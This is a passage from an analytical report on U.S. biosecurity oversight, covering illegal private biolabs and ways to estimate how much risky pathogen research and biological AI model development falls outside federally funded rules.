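Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, reports that a CDC inquiry identified at least 20 infectious agents at the Reedley warehouse, including HIV, tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria. A freezer there was labeled "Ebola". The business also packaged counterfeit pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Honeyman, Moa and colleagues write in *From Reedley to Las Vegas*, an editorial in *Global Biosecurity*, that nobody tested the samples before they were destroyed, so the identifications presumably came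 from labels.

In February 2026, investigators searched a house in Las Vegas that property records linked to the company behind the Reedley site. A locked garage contained refrigerators, vials of unknown liquid, a centrifuge and biosafety cabinets. Investigators took more than 1,000 samples, but in March the FBI said that many materials had degraded in storage, which limited its ability to identify them.

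HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are not select agents, so holding them did not require registration. Ebola virus is a select agent, but only the label suggests that it was there. Institutions must have a biosafety committee if they receive NIH support, but neither account mentions such support. CSET's method can identify a laboratory only if a published paper describes its BSL-3 work. Import permits would not necessarily have helped either because, according to Howell, people associated with the two sites bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers.

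The two sites show that every count can miss a private laboratory, but not how often this happens. Both were linked to the same business, so they are closer to one case than two, and both were discovered by chance. It is also unclear how much research took place at either site. Reedley had laboratory mice, but its known business was test kits. Howell thinks the Las Vegas laboratory kept running while its owner was in federal custody, although badly degraded samples would also be consistent with a garage used for storage. The sites matter for public safety even if no research took place there, but they may add little to a count of uncovered research.

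Illegal laboratories are also hard to count because, according to Honeyman and colleagues, no federal or state law requires approval to open a biological laboratory or to obtain most pathogens. The charges they describe in the Reedley case concern misbranded medical devices, not the possession of pathogens. A more careful owner could perhaps have kept many of the same agents without committing a federal offence.

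### The claim of 500 similar laboratories

Honeyman and colleagues also write that shipping manifests suggest there could be more than 500 laboratories "of a similar nature" across the United States. They cite another source for this and do not explain how the number was derived from the manifests or what makes a laboratory similar. In the same paragraph, they write that the number of illegal laboratories worldwide is unknown.

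A shipping manifest typically lists the goods, the sender and the recipient. It can show that a business received centrifuges, freezers or test kits, perhaps from a supplier that also served the Reedley laboratory, but not that the business has pathogens or grows anything. Hospitals, veterinary clinics, universities and ordinary importers buy the same equipment, and the delivery address may be a warehouse that forwards the goods.

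Shipping data could also miss real laboratories. An owner who buys used equipment from a local business that is closing, and pathogens from an American supplier, may not appear in import records. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 500.

The data would be more useful as a list of places to check. Suppose that analysts found 500 suspicious addresses and inspectors visited a random 50 of them. If two turned out to be unlicensed pathogen laboratories, the best estimate for the whole list would be 20, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 70. Without such inspections, the claim is a reason to investigate further, but it can't provide a numerator for the uncovered share.

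### Why the counts cannot be combined

In the select agent register, 22% of organisations were private in 2024. GAO's older data put the private share of CDC-registered BSL-3 laboratories at 15% in 2008. Both are shares by performer and include nonprofits, most of which probably follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of funding. For companies alone, the shares are 17% and 5%, respectively. Neither CSET's published results nor the raw number of biosafety committees can be used to estimate a private share.

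The 15% private share describes laboratories with select agents and may not hold for the 1,700 American laboratories implied by the 2026 study. If it did, about 255 of them would be private. But the laboratories missing from the select-agent register could have a very different mix of owners. A company has good reason to avoid select agents if it can, since they bring inspections and background checks, while a university may already have the staff to deal with both.

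Adding the counts would be worse, because the same place can appear in several of them. A biotechnology company with a select agent, a BSL-3 laboratory, a biosafety committee and a published paper would be counted four times. The total would still omit the Reedley warehouse.

Capture–recapture, a standard method that ecologists developed to estimate animal populations, can estimate the total number of laboratories from overlapping lists. If one list has 50 private laboratories, another has 40, and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100. The method would require the names on each list, and it assumes that being on one list makes a laboratory no more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. A company that has a biosafety officer and publishes regularly is easy to find in several ways, and one that avoids one register will often avoid the rest. The overlap would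 then be too large and the estimate too low, and the laboratories missed would mostly be those that federal rules are least likely to reach.

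## Papers and grant records sorted by funder

Unlike registers of laboratories, papers and grant records describe individual projects and often name their funders, so they are the most direct way to test a rule that covers only federally funded projects. But they cover government and charitable funding much better than company funding, because companies have less reason to publish and seldom disclose what they spend on a particular pathogen. Governments supplied 63% of the funding counted in the main yearly survey of neglected disease research, though that survey leaves out much of the research that companies expect to profit from. No study of papers or grants seems to have estimated the private share of risky pathogen research in the United States.

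### From acknowledgements to a funding share

Most journals ask authors to state who funded their work. Turning those statements into a funding share takes four steps:

1. Choose papers on the topic, using keywords, subject labels or a trained classifier.
2. Extract the funders' names and match different versions of them, so that "NIAID" and "National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases" count as one funder.
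3. Sort the funders into types, such as federal agencies, foundations and companies.
4. Decide how to count papers that name several funders, and papers that name none.

The fourth step can matter more than the rest. Suppose that of 100 papers, 50 name only federal funders, 20 name both federal and nonfederal funders, 10 name only nonfederal funders, and 20 name no funder. Among the 80 papers that name a funder, 88% had federal money and 38% had nonfederal money. Under project-level reach, one federal grant is enough to bring a project under federal terms, so the uncovered share is the 10 papers with no federal money, or 12.5% of the 80, rather than the 38% with nonfederal money.

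The 12.5% figure excludes the 20 papers that name no funder. The uncovered share of all 100 papers is 10% if federal agencies funded all 20 of those, and 30% if they funded none.

Analysts who drop papers with no listed funder assume that those papers resemble the rest, which is unlikely. A university scientist with an NIH grant is expected to acknowledge it, but a company scientist using the company's own money has no grant to acknowledge, and the paper may mention the company only as the author's employer. The papers with no listed funder therefore probably include a larger share of company research, although some have acknowledgements that the database failed to capture.

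Federal funding can also look more widespread than it is, because scientists sometimes list every grant their laboratory holds, including grants that paid for different experiments.

Papers have one advantage over the spending accounts: they name both the funder and the authors' institutions. An analyst could look up each institution in federal award records to see whether it takes federal life-science money for anything else. In principle, the analyst could then use the same papers to test both a project-level rule and an institution-wide one.

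### Papers on gain and loss of function

CSET, the Georgetown centre that used papers to find BSL-3 laboratories, also used them to map gain-of-function and loss-of-function experiments in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023). Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen better at causing disease, for example by helping it spread or resist drugs. Loss-of-function experiments weaken it, often to make a vaccine or to learn what a gene does.

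They started with PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts. They kept research articles published since 2000 whose subject labels included animals as well as a virus, an infection or another pathogen, which left 159,227 candidates. They then wrote 201 rules of thumb for labelling papers automatically. For example, the word "recombinant" counted in a paper's favour and the phrase "human trial" counted against it. They trained a neural network on these rough labels and used it to identify about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022.

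CSET's biologists then checked samples by hand and estimated that the network found 80% of the relevant papers (its recall) and that 58% of the papers it picked were relevant (its precision). If the 7,000 papers are the network's raw output, only about 4,100 are relevant, and adding the relevant papers it missed brings the total to about 5,100. If the 7,000 already excludes the false positives, the total is closer to 8,800.

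About 53% of the papers, or roughly 3,700, had at least one author at an American institution, compared with 21% for China. This count doesn't show how many of the experiments took place in American laboratories, because two thirds of the papers involved more than one institution, and an American co-author may have analysed data from an experiment in another country.

The study sorts papers by country, pathogen, method and type of collaboration, but not by funder or sector, so it gives no private share. Adding a breakdown by funder would take fairly little work. For the years in question, PubMed labels many papers by type of research support, with separate labels for NIH and other US government money. A single label covers companies, foundations, universities, states and foreign governments, so the labels could separate federal from nonfederal funding but could not isolate companies.

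Even a complete funding breakdown of the 7,000 papers would be a poor guide to dangerous research. Loss-of-function results were nearly twice as common as gain-of-function results, and 29% of papers had both, so roughly half the papers involved any gain of function. Of the 488 papers that the biologists examined in detail, 58% concerned pathogens that call for BSL-2, and fewer than 1% concerned those that call for BSL-4. About a quarter of the papers dealt with vaccine development. A vaccine company's work on weakening a virus would therefore add to the private share of this literature, even though few people worry about such work.

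*Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post about a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, reports that roughly 20,000 PubMed papers have "gain of function" in their title or abstract. Only 15 of them describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for dangerous gain of function research. Much of the difference is because the phrase is also common in genetics research that has nothing to do with microbes.

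The 15 is probably too low as a count of all dangerous experiments, because many researchers who do such work never use the phrase, a point the post makes in its full title. The post also appeared in June 2026, a month before the current policy defined DGOF research, so a count under the new definition could differ. Still, in an afternoon one person could read the acknowledgements of 15 papers, look up the institutions, and report how many had no federal money, whereas 159,227 papers require a classifier.

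With so few papers, each would shift the result by almost seven percentage points. The reader would also learn only about published work.

### AI and biology papers

CSET's other relevant study, Batalis's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, does report on funders, but for a much broader subject. It looks at 15 fast-growing clusters of publications that combine AI and biology. Some of this research uses AI to find disease targets and molecules that might act on them, and some uses it to detect diseases in crops. The clusters come from the Map of Science, a tool from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). According to ETO's *Documentation*, the map sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, based on which papers cite each other and how similar their text is.

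Only about a third of the papers in these clusters (9,109) had any information about funders. Governments were by far the leading funders of those papers. Batalis gives no percentage for the government share and says its exact size is hard to establish because the funding data are incomplete.

It is possible to work out how much the missing data matter. If 9,109 papers are a third of the total, the clusters contain about 27,300 papers, and about 18,200 have no funder information. The government share of all the papers is then:

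government share = (g × 1/3) + (m × 2/3)

In this formula, g is the share of papers with funder information that had government money, and m is the same share for papers without it. Neither number is known. The table shows the result for three values of g, all consistent with governments being the leading funders, and four assumptions about m.

| Government share where funders are known (g) | No missing papers had government money | Half as common in the missing papers | Equally common | All missing papers had government money |
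|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 87% |
| 80% | 27% | 53% | 80% | 93% |
| 95% | 32% | 63% | 95% | 98% |

Funding data are missing for 67% of papers, so the lowest and highest possible estimates of the government-funded share are 67 percentage points apart, whatever the value of g (the government-funded share of papers with data). The extremes are implausible. But if g is 80%, governments would have paid for less than half of this research if they supported fewer than 35% of the papers with missing data. That is conceivable if many of those papers came from companies or from academics working without grants.

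The figure also combines all governments. China's National Natural Science Foundation was the largest single funder in the clusters, and three other Chinese agencies were in the top ten. Batalis reports that two US agencies, NIH and the National Science Foundation, funded "thousands" of the papers. If that means at least 2,000, they supported at least 22% of papers with funder information and at least 7% of all papers in the clusters.

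These figures are low minimums, and they are shares of all papers worldwide. A US funding share would have to count only papers with American authors. Since nearly all NIH and NSF money goes to American institutions, the federal share of American papers must be higher than the federal share of all papers, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

A federally funded paper in these clusters is also not necessarily covered by federal oversight. The July 2026 funding ban leaves out most purely computational work, so a high share of government funding would be weak evidence that the ban covers much of this research. The result is better evidence of how much American research in this field depends on NIH and NSF, which is what Batalis uses it to argue.

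### How much company work goes unpublished

Counts of papers miss unpublished company research, which is also a problem for Gryphon Scientific's estimate. Schuerger and colleagues list this as a limitation of their gain-of-function study, because industry researchers may withhold findings to protect intellectual property.

Counting papers by funder misses some company work published in joint papers. If a drug company and a university publish together and the university scientist acknowledges an NIH grant, the count will record the paper as federally supported. That is correct for the joint project if the grant helped pay for it, but the count doesn't measure the experiments the company did alone before or afterwards.

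The size of the undercount depends on how many papers companies produce per project compared with everyone else. If s is the company share of papers and r is the number of papers per company project divided by the number per other project, then:

company share of projects = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

Suppose companies account for 5% of the papers on some pathogen. If they publish half as many papers per project as other groups, they carry out about 10% of the projects. Their share of projects is 21% if they publish a fifth as many, and 34% if they publish a tenth as many. The same 5% of papers is therefore compatible with a private share well below or well above Gryphon Scientific's estimate of a quarter.

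Nobody seems to have measured r for pathogen research. Measuring it would require a list of company projects compiled independently of publications, and the United States has no such list. Canada might be a better place to try because it licenses private pathogen facilities. A researcher with access to the licence records could check how many private and academic licence holders had published on the pathogens they hold. This would provide a measured value to use in place of a guess, although it might not apply to American companies.

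### What funders report spending

Grant records avoid some of these problems because they document the funding itself. They include projects that failed or never led to a paper. But they cover only the funders who share them, and companies again share the least.

G-FINDER is a yearly survey of funding for research on new products for neglected diseases, which mainly affect poorer countries. It has run since 2007 and is now funded by the Gates Foundation. Governments, charities, companies and research institutions report what they spent on everything from basic research to studies of products already on the market. The total for 2023 was $4.17 billion, almost unchanged from 2022, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments provided 63% of the money, the lowest share on record.

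The other 37%, about $1.5 billion, came mainly from philanthropic funders and companies. Impact Global Health publishes company spending only as anonymous totals, divided between multinational drug makers and smaller firms. Readers therefore cannot separate American companies' spending from foreign companies' spending, or match either to a laboratory or a federal award.

The government share includes foreign governments, so it is not a federal share. For HIV, however, the survey reports year-on-year changes in enough detail to estimate how much came from each of the three largest funders. Company funding for HIV research fell by $75 million, or 35%, in 2023, so it was about $214 million in 2022 and $139 million in 2023. The same method works for NIH and the Gates Foundation, but the NIH estimate is less precise because rounding affects a small percentage change more.

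| Funder of HIV research | Change in 2023 | Estimated 2023 spending | Share of the $1,269 million total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | −$55 million (−6%) | $780–950 million | 62–75% |
| Companies | −$75 million (−35%) | About $140 million | 11% |
| Gates Foundation | +$12 million (+10%) | $120–145 million | 10–11% |

NIH alone paid for about two thirds of the HIV research in the survey. Most of this work probably took place in the United States, because rich countries give about 90% of their global health research money to domestic institutions, according to Devex, a global development news outlet.

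Tuberculosis funding follows a different pattern. NIH was still the largest funder in 2023, but its spending fell for the fourth year in a row. The Gates Foundation increased its spending by $61 million (38%) to roughly $220 million, or 27% of the total. Much of the increase went towards a late-stage vaccine trial. A nonfederal share can therefore rise quickly without any new laboratory work on the pathogen, as in the national spending accounts.

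Several kinds of company spending are missing from G-FINDER:

- For some diseases, including HIV, it counts certain products only if they are meant for low- and middle-income countries. A company's spending on an HIV drug for the American market may not appear.
- It leaves out in-kind contributions, because they are hard to value. If a company lends a charity its laboratory and staff, the survey records nothing.
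- It depends on who answers. Total funding fell by $29 million in 2023, but by $70 million after adjusting for changes in which organisations took part.

The survey's focus on diseases whose patients can pay little matters most for the private share, because companies have least reason to invest in those diseases. The survey's 11% company share for HIV research is therefore no guide to the company share of all HIV research.

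The neglected disease figures also exclude emerging infections such as Ebola, which G-FINDER covers in companion reports. The 63% government share is therefore weak evidence of who funds research on the pathogens that cause the most concern.

Pandemic PACT, a grant tracker run from the University of Oxford, comes closer to those pathogens, covering families with a high risk of causing an international emergency, such as the coronaviruses, the influenza viruses and the family that includes Ebola. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026) covers 28,176 awards from 330 funders that started in January 2020 or later. The awards were worth at least $25.9 billion as of December 2025.

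Pandemic PACT's researchers collect records from funders' databases or directly from the funders, and at least two reviewers check how each award is classified. Like G-FINDER, Pandemic PACT includes work on vaccines and treatments as well as laboratory research. G-FINDER counts what funders have paid out, while Pandemic PACT records new funding commitments, so adding the two together would count some money twice, once when it was committed and again when it was paid.

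Pandemic PACT tracks only non-commercial funders, so its $25.9 billion excludes company spending and cannot be used to calculate companies' share of research funding. It also records only the institution that leads each award. If a university uses part of its grant to hire a contract laboratory, the money is still listed under the university.

The dollar total is a minimum because amounts are available for only 76% of awards. If the other awards were the same size on average, the total would be about $34 billion. Over six years, the two totals come to $4.3 billion and $5.7 billion a year.

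On those figures, companies would account for a quarter of the combined total if they spent between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion a year of their own money on the same pathogens worldwide. That is between 1% and 2% of what drug makers spent on R&D in the United States alone in 2022. With COVID-19 vaccines and treatments included, companies could easily have spent more than that, but grant records can't be used to check.

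### How many federal projects there are

For the riskiest research, the number of projects under federal oversight is very small. HHS began reviewing proposals for enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research in 2017 and had reviewed three by September 2022, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). All three involved influenza and were referred by NIH's infectious disease institute. Two went ahead. NIH had first funded both in 2013, and a government-wide funding pause applied to both the following year. The researchers on the third proposal switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens, and NIH then funded it.

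GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) records that the number of projects had reached four by July 2025. NIH did not fund the fourth. Only two therefore seem to have gone ahead as enhanced pathogen research under the 2017 framework, and both had ended by January 2023.

Wider definitions give larger numbers. NIH identified 21 projects with experiments that fell under the 2014 pause on certain work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Between late 2017 and mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents or toxins on the government's dual-use list. Most of these probably did not count as dual-use research of concern, because working with a listed agent was only the first condition.

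The amount of private work needed to reach a given share of the total depends on the definition. The last column below shows how many private projects of the same kind would make up a quarter of the total.

| Federal projects counted | Number | Private projects needed for a 25% private share |
|---|---|---|
| Went ahead as enhanced pathogen research under the 2017 framework | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Referred for HHS review, 2017 to July 2025 | 4 | About 1 |
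| Identified by NIH under the 2014 pause | 21 | 7 |
| NIH proposals and projects with agents on the dual-use list, per year | 200–300 | 67–100 |

The narrowest definition covers so few projects that a percentage is almost meaningless. One private project would make the private share a third, and two would make it half. For research this rare, the number of private projects is more useful to report than their share.

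The count of four also depends on what NIH chose to refer. The framework covered research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for what that phrase meant. The framework also excluded surveillance and vaccine production. NIH did not refer a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses, because nobody had shown that the viruses in the project could infect people. After the group reported making hybrid viruses similar to SARS, NIH required it to stop work on any hybrid that grew much faster than expected. Another official might have referred the project, and a looser standard might have produced many more than four referrals.

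The count also leaves out any project that did not seek HHS funding. White House science officials told GAO that they had aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded work because they understood that federal money supported most research on enhanced pathogens. Neither they nor National Security Council staff could say, when asked, how much of that research was privately funded.

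## Biological AI models sorted by who built and paid for them

Two databases each list more than 1,100 biological AI models, which are trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, but neither has published a breakdown by funder. Universities built most of the models that appear in papers, but companies and nonprofit institutes trained the largest ones, so the private share depends heavily on how the models are weighted. The private share also matters less for oversight here than in laboratory work, because the July 2026 policy does not cover most purely computational research, even when a federal agency pays for it.

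### How the databases find models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, built the larger database. For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, the group searched three academic sources and found about 34,000 candidate papers. One language model screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, and another extracted details such as each model's name, category and training data. This process identified 1,196 models released since about September 2024.

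Epoch's researchers checked 72 "notable" models by hand. A model could qualify as notable through citations, publication in *Nature* or *Science*, popularity among programmers, or its developers' reputation.

The second database is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It aims to identify tools that someone could misuse. In the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026), a RAND Europe researcher, explains that the team gathered 1,131 tools from 76 countries, with 890 from a literature search, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. The team narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier of the field, then assessed 57 of them in depth.

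The similar totals are a coincidence. Epoch's count covers only recent releases and includes general-purpose language models. Epoch also adapted its categories from the Index, so many tools probably appear in both databases, and adding the totals would count those tools twice.

### Who built them, and where

Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch's database, followed by research institutes and then companies. The text of Epoch's report gives no percentage for this, and Epoch has information about the developer's organisation for only 865 models (72%). If universities built 80% of those, for example, their share of all 1,196 models could be from 58% to 86%.

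Companies are much more prominent among the 72 notable models, partly because Epoch includes frontier large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build nearly all of these. Epoch does not state how many it includes, but there are about 22, judging by its figures on safeguards. If all of them are notable, they make up nearly a third of that group. A count of who builds specialised biology tools should exclude them.

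The database also misses company models that nobody has described in a paper. Epoch acknowledges that it knows little about what drug and biotechnology companies develop for their own use. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, names two companies, Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, that give outsiders no access to their latest models. Companies' share of all models is therefore probably higher than their share of published ones.

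Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes an older dataset that held 368 models in June 2025. Epoch sorted the models, including those it counted as company models, by their authors' employers rather than by who funded them. A model counts as a collaboration between industry and academia if at least 30% of its authors come from each.

The United States and China together account for most of the models in the 2026 database. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon paper, took 361 protein engineering models from Epoch's data and assigned 103 to a country, using the address of each paper's corresponding author. Of those 103, 42 (41%) were American. Because the other 258 were unassigned, the American share of all 361 could be anywhere from 12% to 83%, though it is unlikely to be near either end.

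The Index is less useful for this purpose because its published results do not sort tools by type of developer. Outsiders cannot do the sorting themselves because the names of the 57 tools it assessed in depth are confidential, apparently to avoid helping people who might misuse them. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and Manlangit and colleagues report that the United States ranked first among contributors.

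### Five leading American models

The small sample of well-known American models below, chosen by judgement rather than at random, illustrates the problem of sorting models by funder. It includes a DNA model (Evo 2), three models that work mainly with proteins and other molecules, and a language model that OpenAI built for biology and drug discovery.

| Model | Developer | Type of developer | Where federal money could enter |
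|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute | Nonprofit | Grants held by academic co-authors |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | Company | Public training data |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and Recursion | University and company | Grants held by MIT scientists |
| RFdiffusion3 | University of Washington | University | Grants held by the university's scientists |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Company | Public training data |

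Companies alone built two of the five models, or 40%. Adding the nonprofit brings the private share to 60%, and adding the joint project with Recursion, a drug discovery company, brings it to 80%. These percentages are based on who built the models, not who paid for them.

The share by funder is harder to establish. The uncovered share under project-level reach is 40% if the two company models had no federal money and the other three had some, and 100% if none of the five had any. The lower end seems more likely, since federal agencies pay for more than half of university life-science research and Batalis found that NIH and NSF support a great deal of American research that combines AI and biology.

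Even complete acknowledgements can be hard to interpret. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, a 2026 paper from a Harvard group, credits 19 sources of support besides its authors' graduate fellowships. Ten are companies, including Amazon, Google, Pfizer and Roche, and only one is a federal grant, from NSF. Most of the rest are foundations, charities or parts of Harvard.

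Five percent of this project's funders are federal, but the whole project counts as federally funded under a project-level rule. The acknowledgement doesn't list amounts, so the NSF grant could have paid for most of the work or for a few weeks of one scientist's time.

### Weighting by computing power

Counting models equally gives a student's project the same weight as Evo 2. One alternative is to weight each model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Epoch AI estimates this for language models with a rule of thumb:

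training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. When a paper doesn't report enough detail for this formula, Epoch works from the type of chip, the number of chips and how long they ran.

Estimates of the computing used to train biological models range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, a ten-million-fold difference. DNABERT, an academic DNA model, took 25 days to train on eight consumer graphics cards, or roughly 10²⁰ operations. If 1,195 of the models in Epoch's database each used as much computing as DNABERT and one used 10²⁴ operations, that one would account for about 89% of the total.

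The table below shows how this changes the private share in the sample of five. It assumes 10²⁴ operations each for Evo 2 and ESM3, the top of Epoch's range, and 10²² each for Boltz-2 and RFdiffusion3. It assumes 10²⁶ for GPT-Rosalind because Epoch puts frontier language models at about a hundred times the compute of the largest biology-specific ones. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

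| Type of developer | Equal weight, all five | By compute, all five | By compute, without GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 40% | 99% | 49.5% |
| Nonprofit | 20% | 1% | 49.5% |
| University and company | 20% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| University | 20% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

The university's own model falls from a fifth of the sample to almost nothing. Counting a language model adapted for biology as a biological model raises the company share from about half to 99%. Most of the computing behind such a model probably went into general abilities unrelated to biology, which is a good reason to report it separately.

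Whether compute is the right weight is debatable. *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026), a paper proposing a modular model of the cell, asserts that only a few well-funded institutions and industry partners can afford to train the best foundation models, which need thousands of chips for months. That may be true of the largest models, but Epoch AI doubts that compute is the main constraint on biological AI and thinks the availability and quality of data matter more. It also thinks compute may be even less relevant to a model's potential for misuse.

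Most models in the database are small. A specialised tool that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity could matter far more for biosecurity than a huge general protein model, yet it would add almost nothing to a count weighted by compute. Weighting by compute is therefore a better guide to who can train the biggest models than to where the risk lies.

Many models also lack compute estimates. Epoch's 2025 dataset has them for only 147 of 368 models, and the 2026 report for only a small subset. Papers on large models may be more likely to report the details needed for an estimate, in which case the available estimates would overstate the typical size.

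### Weighting by use

A model that thousands of scientists rely on arguably deserves more weight than one that nobody has used since its paper came out. There is no census of users, but Epoch recorded which models were fine-tuned from an existing model, which is a useful substitute. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further for their own task, and 253 of Epoch's 1,196 models were made this way.

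Four base models were the basis for 87 derived models. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, was the basis for 58, and ProtBERT, from a team led by a German university, was the basis for 15. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, and ProtGPT2, from another German university, were the basis for seven each. The two company models, ESM-2 and AlphaFold2, therefore account for 65 of the 87 derived models, or 75%. A university's model can be built on a company's model, even in a database where universities dominate.

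This measure favours models that developers can download and adapt. It doesn't count a scientist's daily use of AlphaFold2 through a website, or a drug company's closed model that guides hundreds of experiments. It also favours older models, which have had more time to attract followers.

Among the five American models, weighting by use would probably raise the university-linked share. NTI describes Boltz-2 as widely used for predicting protein structures, and the University of Washington has released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. OpenAI, by contrast, launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for approved customers. Weighting by use could therefore have the opposite effect on the private share from weighting by compute.

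### Mixed cases

Many models have both public and private support, and some have changed hands. Former Meta scientists founded EvolutionaryScale and built ESM3 there. Biohub, the research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, then bought the company. This line of research has therefore belonged to a technology company, a start-up and a philanthropic institute, but its status under a rule tied to federal grants has not changed. A database that updates the developer's name after a sale would move ESM3 from company to nonprofit, even though the sale did not affect how the model was trained.

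Boltz began at a university and is now a company that has agreed to train models on Pfizer's proprietary data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, developed Evo 2 with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose cloud service supplied the machines. When a company provides computing time free or at a discount, the contribution may not appear in any research budget, although it can be the most expensive part of the project.

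The government can also develop models itself. In the Department of Energy's OPAL project, researchers from four national laboratories and industry are building biological foundation models, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Berkeley Lab Leads DOE Initiative to Build AI Foundation Models for BioDesign*. If a company later adapts one of these models with its own money, the original would count as federal and the adapted version as private.

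Public and private support mix most often through training data. Of the 1,009 models for which Epoch identified the training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, and 93 used UniProt, a public catalogue of protein sequences. Federal agencies have paid for much of the work behind both, so a company that trains a model on either one benefits from decades of public spending.

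Citing Epoch, the investor Bessemer Venture Partners says in *Building biology native data infrastructure for the AI era* that nearly 63% of models were trained on these two databases. In the 2026 data, the share is at most 25%, even if no model used both. The higher figure probably reflects an earlier selection in which protein models were more common. Many models also build on base models already trained on these databases, so the share including indirect use must be higher than 25%.

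None of this brings a company under funding-linked oversight, because anyone can download a protein structure without accepting a federal award. A developer can therefore have no obligations under that oversight even when federal money was essential to its model.

If federal agencies hold restricted data that companies want, they could attach conditions to the data instead of to a grant. NTI notes that a White House order of November 2025 on AI for science calls for "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for collaborators outside the federal government. But NTI expects private datasets to matter more in the future, and a company that relies on its own data would not need to accept such conditions.

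### Private money, promised and spent

Private investors and donors have put a lot of money into this field recently, but the announcements mix several kinds of payment. The figures below for start-ups come from *Radical Numerics raises $50M seed for biological AI models*, a 2026 news report. Those for Biohub and the drug company Eli Lilly come from *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, a newsletter, and those for Anthropic come from NTI.

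| Announcement | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for 135 AI drug development start-ups, 2025 | $3.2 billion | Money raised, to be spent over several years |
| Lilly's agreement with Profluent, a protein design company | Up to $2.25 billion | Payments due only if the work reaches agreed milestones |
| Biohub's datasets for models of the cell | $500 million | A commitment |
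| Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio | $400 million, reported | A price paid to the company's owners |
| Radical Numerics' first large funding round | $50 million | Money raised |

These five amounts add up to $6.4 billion, but the total is meaningless because none of them is a year's research spending. Profluent may never receive most of the $2.25 billion, since drug projects often fail before the later milestones. The money spent to buy Coefficient Bio went to its shareholders and did not itself fund any experiments. The venture capital averages about $24 million per start-up, and much of it will go to laboratory work, clinical trials and salaries unrelated to training models.

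The federal survey figure for drug makers' AI research, $0.2 billion in 2022, is far smaller than the announced amounts. It is old and probably too narrow, because a company might report an AI project as biotechnology instead. Spending on the models must lie somewhere between the survey figure and the announced amounts, and the available data are not enough to narrow that range.

Private funding and development of biological AI are growing, though the amount of growth is less clear. Venture investors have put more than $17 billion into AI drug discovery since 2019, a good part of it in 2025 alone. General AI companies have also moved into biology. Anthropic has partnered with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, while OpenAI works with the biotechnology companies Ginkgo Bioworks and Retro Biosciences. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, attributes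 the performance of its latest drug design system partly to data and methods it keeps private.

NTI reports that federal research funding cuts have left some academic laboratories able to continue existing work but not to start anything new. Fewer new university models would raise the private share of releases, but the change may take time to appear in Epoch's database because papers can come out a year or two after a grant ends.

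### What the 2024 and 2026 policies do with computational work

In laboratory biology, the source of funding determines whether a rule applies. This is seldom true for AI models, because the main federal policies on risky research have never placed binding limits on most purely computational (in silico) work.

The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* did not cover such research but offered voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that could produce models directly enabling the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. Institutions would weigh the benefits against the risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share the results responsibly. The guidance applied "regardless of funding source".

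The U.S. government's July 2026 policy does not prohibit developing models and software or using them to design new biological agents, with one exception for "entities of concern". The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make or modify an agent that came out of computational work, if doing so would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research.

A federally funded university group could therefore train a model to design viral genomes without breaching the ban. If the group then applied for federal money to build one of those viruses in a laboratory, and the result might be dangerous in one of the listed ways, the proposal would need outside review or be ineligible. A company with no federal money could also train such a model, and could build the virus without federal review under this policy.

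Modelling projects that are not prohibited are still not quite exempt, because the institution-wide duty to evaluate life-science research applies and the policy's definition of such research includes bioinformatics. But institutions must check projects against definitions that cover research "with a biological agent", such as a microbe or a toxin. A computer model is not an agent, so most modelling projects would probably pass this evaluation quickly, though agency guidance could require more.

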